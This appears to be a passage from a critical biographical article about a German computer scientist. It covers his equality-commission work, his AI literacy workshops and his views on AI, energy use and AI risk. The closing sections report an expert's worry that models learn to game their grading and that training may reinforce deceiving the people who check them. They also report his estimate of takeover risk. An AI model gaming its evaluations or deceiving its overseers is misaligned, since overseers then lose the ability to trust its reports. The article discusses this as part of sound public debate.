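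The commission found that almost half of women get no digital device from their employer, compared with a fifth of men, according to Equal Pay Day's *Themenblatt 4 Mobiles Arbeiten* (2021). Part of the gap must come from the jobs people do, since a nurse is less likely than an engineer to get a laptop, but it still affects who can work from home. The commission wanted a legal right to mobile work, along with rules on voluntariness, health and insurance, according to HWR Berlin, Yollu-Tok's university.

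All eleven members are jointly responsible for the opinion. In its account of computing, people translate the world into data and somebody has to interpret the output. This account resembles the passage on calculating and deciding in *Gewissensbisse*, but Draude works on similar questions, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Ullrich wrote that part of the opinion.

The cabinet adopted its response on 9 June 2021, according to the federal government's version for the upper house (Bundesregierung, 2021). The version for the lower house discussed "selected" recommendations. An election followed in September, and in April 2022 the National Council of German Women's Organisations was still urging the new government to act on the digital recommendations (Deutscher Frauenrat, *Bundesregierung muss digitalpolitische Empfehlungen aus dem 3. Gleichstellungsbericht als Handlungsgrundlage nutzen*,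 2022).

One of the commission's recommendations, for an institution to pass on knowledge about equality, does match something the government did. A law creating a federal foundation with that task took effect on 28 May 2021, according to the Bundesstiftung Gleichstellung (2024). But parliament had the law ready within four months of the handover of the opinion, so the plan was probably older. For the fourth report, the Bundesregierung (2025) turned to a different subject, the social and ecological transformation.

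### Other memberships

Ullrich's institute profile, from about 2023, lists him as co-chair of the research ethics commission at TU Berlin. It also lists him as a German representative in the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), where he has been on the advisory board of TC 9, its committee on computing and society, since 2019. He belongs to the FIfF, which had about 700 members (FIfF, 2020), and to a Federation of German Scientists study group on digitalisation. Within the GI, he is also active in a group on digitalisation and sustainability, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Mitglieder der Fachgruppe*.

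## Teaching the public how AI works, and his views on AI

Ullrich teaches people outside computer science how AI works, usually by having them build or act out a small version of it. In his institute profile, he calls AI "the Rorschach test of our time", because people read their wishes and worries into a branch of computer science. He argues that when a complicated system puts out a number, somebody still has to interpret it, so he wants everyone affected by such systems to understand the basics of how they work.

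### The Turing Bus

The Turing Bus, which Ullrich helped conceive, was a travelling series of free workshops for people aged 15 to 19, mostly at schools in small towns. The GI ran it with the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, an association that campaigns for open data. The federal research ministry paid for it as part of the Wissenschaftsjahr ("Science Year"), its annual programme for bringing research to the public. Bela Seeger and Andrea Knaut, who had edited the book for Coy with Ullrich, led the project in 2019. Ullrich doesn't appear in the project's flyer or tour announcements, so it is unclear how much of the teaching he did.

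Sources differ on the project's dates. The first tour began on 22 May 2018 at a school in Bernau, near Berlin, according to Wissenschaftsjahr's *Informatik, Elektronik, Programmieren* (2018). The second began a year later and ended in Speyer on 12 September 2019, according to Wissenschaftsjahr's *Turing-Bus besucht Niedersachsen, NRW und Rheinland-Pfalz im September* (2019). Ullrich's profile dates the project to 2018–2020. The organisers had promised to publish their teaching materials for free use and may have continued that work into 2020, but no record of a tour that year has been found.

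The flyer, Turing-Bus (2019), describes a 90-minute workshop in which participants build a learning machine from matchboxes and coloured buttons. It is based on MENACE, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie built in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and each colour for a possible move. To make a move, the players draw a button at random from the box for the current position. After the game they add buttons for the moves that led to a win and remove buttons for those that led to a loss.

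A box might hold four red and four blue buttons, which gives each move a probability of 1/2. If red leads to a win and the players add three red buttons, the probability of red rises to 7/11, about 64%. If red leads to a loss and they remove the button they drew, it falls to 3/7, about 43%. After enough games the boxes play well, although nobody has given them a strategy or would say that a matchbox understands the game.

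In another 90-minute workshop, participants connect sensors to small, cheap computers, record their own dataset and discuss the damage bad data can do. In the 45-minute modules, participants learn what an algorithm is from card tricks, discuss one of the Gewissensbits cases, or re-enact the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by their written answers. At a school in Gifhorn, the team planned to stage the test before a "robot court". In Fürstenberg, north of Berlin, pupils could also program a chatbot or work with a laser cutter, according to Wissenschaftsjahr's *Bildungsprojekt „Turing-Bus“ bringt Informatik in den ländlichen Raum* (2019).

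Knaut said at the time that pupils see the much-advertised AI far more realistically once they program it themselves. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the Turing Bus or of Ullrich's later formats. The organisers reported that the stops in early summer 2019 were very popular, which is little evidence of what pupils learned. Ullrich planned to evaluate the practical workshop he was developing in 2022 and 2023, but no results appear to be public. Because the bus usually stayed for one day, the most useful evaluation would test what pupils still understood some months later.

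### A game with dragons and a workshop with trees

At re:publica 2024, a large Berlin conference on digital culture, Ullrich offered a role-playing game for six to twelve people. Ullrich explained in *Discourse, Data, and Dragons* (2024) that the players use their own ideas to fight species extinction, marine pollution and climate catastrophe under time pressure. Each player has personal goals, biases, strengths and weaknesses, so the group has to keep renegotiating what to do. Their tools are sensors, Raspberry Pi computers, pens and paper.

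The most unusual rule is that players may communicate only in machine-readable form. A player who thinks a river is dirty might, for instance, have to send a place, a substance and a concentration, and would find that "dirty" has no agreed value. The players act out how information moves between computers and notice what gets lost. In his announcement, Ullrich adds that people can only measure what is measurable and worth the effort. "AI unplugged" mini-games teach the principles of AI without a computer.

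In *CfP Bildung, Bits & Bäume, 16.9.2025, @INF25, Potsdam* (Ullrich, 2025), he invited teachers and other educators to a one-day workshop combining the same subjects at the GI's annual conference. A second message corrected the workshop's date to 19 September. He and his co-organiser wanted to connect the GI's school standards for informatics with the German education ministers' recommendation on sustainable development, add a little critical AI literacy, "sparingly", and give participants practical results to take home. CSAuthors lists a conference paper about the event, with a subtitle describing it as a constructivist workshop for general education in informatics "within planetary boundaries". Constructivism is the theory that learners build their own knowledge, and Papert's constructionism grew out of it. No account of what the participants made has turned up.

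### The argument for critical AI literacy

Ullrich and Reinhard Messerschmidt, a colleague at the AI Ideas Workshop, set out the theory behind these formats in *Critical AI Literacy for the Common Good* (2024). They define AI as "a heuristic data mining machine", a tool that searches data for patterns using methods that usually work but are not guaranteed to. They discuss machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples, and set aside general AI that could match people in every area as science fiction.

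Ullrich and Messerschmidt attribute AI hype to a collective delusion that more is going on in these systems than a technical explanation can cover. They argue that everyday vocabulary encourages this, since even computer scientists write that machines "learn", "decide" and "remember". In their view, politicians and companies have no reason to correct the mistake, because fear of AI and enthusiasm for it both attract votes and investment. Their example is billionaires who call for a pause in AI research and then acquire an AI company. They presumably mean Elon Musk, who signed an open letter calling for such a pause in March 2023 and presented his own company, xAI, that July.

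A claim made by someone with an incentive to exaggerate may still be true, but it is worth checking. Ullrich and Messerschmidt want the public to be able to check such claims, an aim that again draws on Kant's public use of reason. They argue that civil society has no direct access to research and depends on science journalists, institutes and associations to make it accessible. They consider information technology complex but "not particularly complicated", and believe anyone willing to learn can understand enough of it.

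Ullrich and Messerschmidt use the Dagstuhl Declaration, which the GI published in 2016, for the content of such teaching. Under the declaration, teachers should cover how digital technology works, how it affects people and society, and how to choose and use it for a purpose. In a lesson on chatbots, a class would ask how the program produces a sentence, what happens to journalism if many people rely on such sentences, and whether a chatbot is the right tool for their homework. The two also place their idea in a draft UNESCO framework with the levels "understand", "apply" and "create". They focus mainly on understanding, and have people make things to reach it.

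Ullrich and Messerschmidt doubt that it is enough for developers to build systems that explain themselves. A second AI system can highlight the parts of a picture that led the first to its answer, but this only produces an explanation that most people find plausible. The stated reason can differ from the real cause, as it can when an employer explains why an applicant didn't get the job. Users would also need a reason to trust the second system, and any further system used to explain it. Learning by making has the same problem, though less obviously. Someone who has built a matchbox machine knows how such systems learn in general, but still can't tell why a particular bank's model refused a loan.

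They also recommend testing chatbots with questions. A request for ten important philosophers typically produced ten men from the Western tradition. When the user asked for women and for thinkers from other cultures, ChatGPT apologised and changed the list. In December 2022 and again in February 2024, they asked ChatGPT how AI relates to sustainability. The earlier answers focused on how AI could help sustainability and left out its own energy use. Whether such matters came up depended largely on hints in the question. A few prompts are too few to measure bias, since answers vary between attempts, but the exercise shows pupils how strongly the wording of a question shapes the answer.

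### Fairy tales, rankings and ravens

Ullrich and Messerschmidt explain how a language model works by imagining one trained on all the storybooks in a country's libraries. The model learns to guess the next word, so that "Once upon a" leads to "time". In a sentence about what a knight wants to do, it will probably have him defeat a dragon. Ullrich and Messerschmidt would prefer that he save the dragon, because in their example dragons are an endangered species, so they count "defeat" as wrong. The example shows that a statistically likely sentence may not be a desirable one.

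However, Ullrich and Messerschmidt introduce the moral correction too early. In the first phase, pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the model slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, the quantity Shannon used to measure information. In a library full of stories about dragon-slayers, "defeat" is the right answer at this stage. Ullrich and Messerschmidt also write that only systems with high grades go on to the next phase, but developers normally keep improving a single model rather than selecting from many.

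The preference for saving dragons is added later, in fine-tuning. In the method OpenAI published in 2022 and adapted for ChatGPT, people first write example answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. Then people rank several of its answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

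Ullrich and Messerschmidt describe the ranking and the reward model correctly but place them in the prediction phase, when a user types a question and gets an answer. By then the ranking is over and the model's parameters are fixed, although a company may collect users' ratings for a later round of training. The mistake matters for teaching because pupils could think that people check each answer as it appears, and might miss the stage at which a company decides what its model should do about dragons.

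Their account of image generators is less accurate. They write that a program asked for a raven on a tree makes thousands of images until another AI system classifies one as "raven on a tree". Stable Diffusion, one of the two systems they name as dominating the debate, works differently. Its developers added random noise to real pictures and trained a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise it estimates, typically over a few dozen steps. The prompt guides each estimate. This process gradually produces a single clear image, without needing a classifier to accept it.

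The description does fit some older methods. In 2021, OpenAI generated 512 images per caption with its first DALL·E and used another model, CLIP, to pick the best. That same year, hobbyists made pictures by altering coloured blobs until CLIP matched them to a phrase. By 2024 neither was the usual way to make an image, and an explanation meant to demystify the technology should describe current methods.

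### A dead end

Ullrich and Messerschmidt admit in a footnote that critical articles about AI also go out of date quickly, and that they wrote their first draft more than a year before publication. That draft therefore dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Ullrich has continued to speak about AI, but the available announcements give only his topics. BilRess-Netzwerk (2025), a German network for education about natural resources, announced him for a conference in Frankfurt on how AI could help people use resources responsibly. In Berlin in 2026 he spoke about convenience and the loss of judgement. Neither topic suggests that he has changed his mind, but no recent interview that would settle the question has turned up.

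Ullrich and Messerschmidt wrote that the data-driven approach to AI had been "at a dead end for years", a claim they took from the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who made the case in 2018. Of their claims, this one has aged worst. They argued that the world changes, while a model reflects the data it learned from. Developers can't patch a wrong answer as they patch ordinary software, so they have to retrain the model, which introduces new errors, or add filters, which also need checking.

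AI capabilities have since grown very fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

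Mathematics offers an even clearer example. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step. The problem concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

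Today's systems no longer depend on collected text alone, since developers also train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and let them use other programs. Ullrich could point this out in reply, and it would support part of Marcus's criticism. But these systems are still neural networks that learn from examples and feedback, the approach that Ullrich and Messerschmidt thought could go no further. They also cited a 2023 Stanford study that questioned "emergent" abilities in large models. The study disputed that such abilities appear suddenly, which is compatible with steady improvement.

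The underlying mistake is to infer modest abilities from a simple mechanism. Ullrich and Messerschmidt are right that a few paragraphs can explain how a language model is trained, but nobody could have predicted from those paragraphs which theorems the model would prove. Even the matchboxes play better than most people would expect from their rule.

The case for critical AI literacy doesn't depend on AI being a dead end. Ullrich and Messerschmidt want people to know what machines can't do yet, what they can't do in principle and what they should never do. Technical progress reduces what machines can't do yet, but it doesn't change what they shouldn't do. Weizenbaum's criticism didn't depend on AI failing either.

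### Energy

Ullrich and Messerschmidt wrote that most AI uses far too much energy, both in training and in use. They make an exception for systems with a demonstrable benefit, for example to the energy transition. They add that simple statistical methods often do as well as a large neural network with much less effort.

They wrongly say that training a model with several billion parameters takes almost half a year. Meta's researchers reported that training the largest LLaMA model, the article's main example, took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, even though it has 65 billion parameters. The half-year figure may come from the development of the whole family of models, which took about five months and used roughly 2,600 megawatt-hours.

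The larger claim depends on whether one counts a single request or total use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. A person who asks a few questions a day therefore hardly adds to their electricity use, though an AI agent that works for hours needs far more. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030. Only part of this is for AI, but the agency named AI as the main reason for the growth.

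These figures support concern about total consumption more than they support the claim that it is "far too" high. Whether it is too high depends on what people get for it, and Ullrich and Messerschmidt call for that comparison but don't make it for any particular system. The comparison has become harder since 2024 because AI's electricity use and usefulness have both risen.

### Present exploitation and "powerful digital minds"

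Ullrich and Messerschmidt "completely agree" with the computational linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and their co-authors that concern about AI should focus on companies' exploitative practices, not on imaginary "powerful digital minds". Bender, Gebru and their colleagues made this argument in response to the 2023 call for a pause.

Their reasons are mostly about problems that already existed. Poorly paid workers label data and filter out disturbing material, which harms their mental health. Companies build their systems on the intellectual work of millions of people, and a few of these companies gain power over everyone who comes to depend on them. Unlabelled machine-written text weakens the trust on which science, journalism and democracy rely. They think talk of future superintelligence draws attention away from these problems and flatters the companies, since a firm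 that says its product might end the world is implying that the product is extremely powerful. They quote Sasha Luccioni, a climate researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who called the focus on existential risk a distraction.

These harms are real, and progress in mathematics doesn't make a content filterer's job less distressing. The weak point is the word "imaginary". In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures. Christiano helped pioneer training from human feedback, the technique behind the rankings in the fairy-tale example. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

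That argument doesn't assume a digital mind in the sense that Ullrich and Messerschmidt object to, and it applies whether or not a model is conscious or understands anything. It starts from the mechanism they want the public to learn, in which a reward model scores the answers and training favours whatever scores well. If a model can get a high score by deceiving the people who check its work, training may reinforce the deception, which can do more harm if the model is more capable. A high risk within three years is one expert's judgement and may well be wrong, but somebody who has followed the demystified explanation has more reason to take the worry seriously.

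People can also see AI as a tool and still worry about its power. Müller reports in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards* that Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defended a positive idea of "weak AI" in a 2026 interview with the GI. Sonntag also warned in the interview that highly capable systems are coming into use before society has established safeguards and meaningful oversight. Ullrich and Messerschmidt want regulation as well, chiefly to protect people from the companies. Much of what they ask for, such as open information about training data and hidden instructions, would also help outsiders tell whether a model is gaming its tests.
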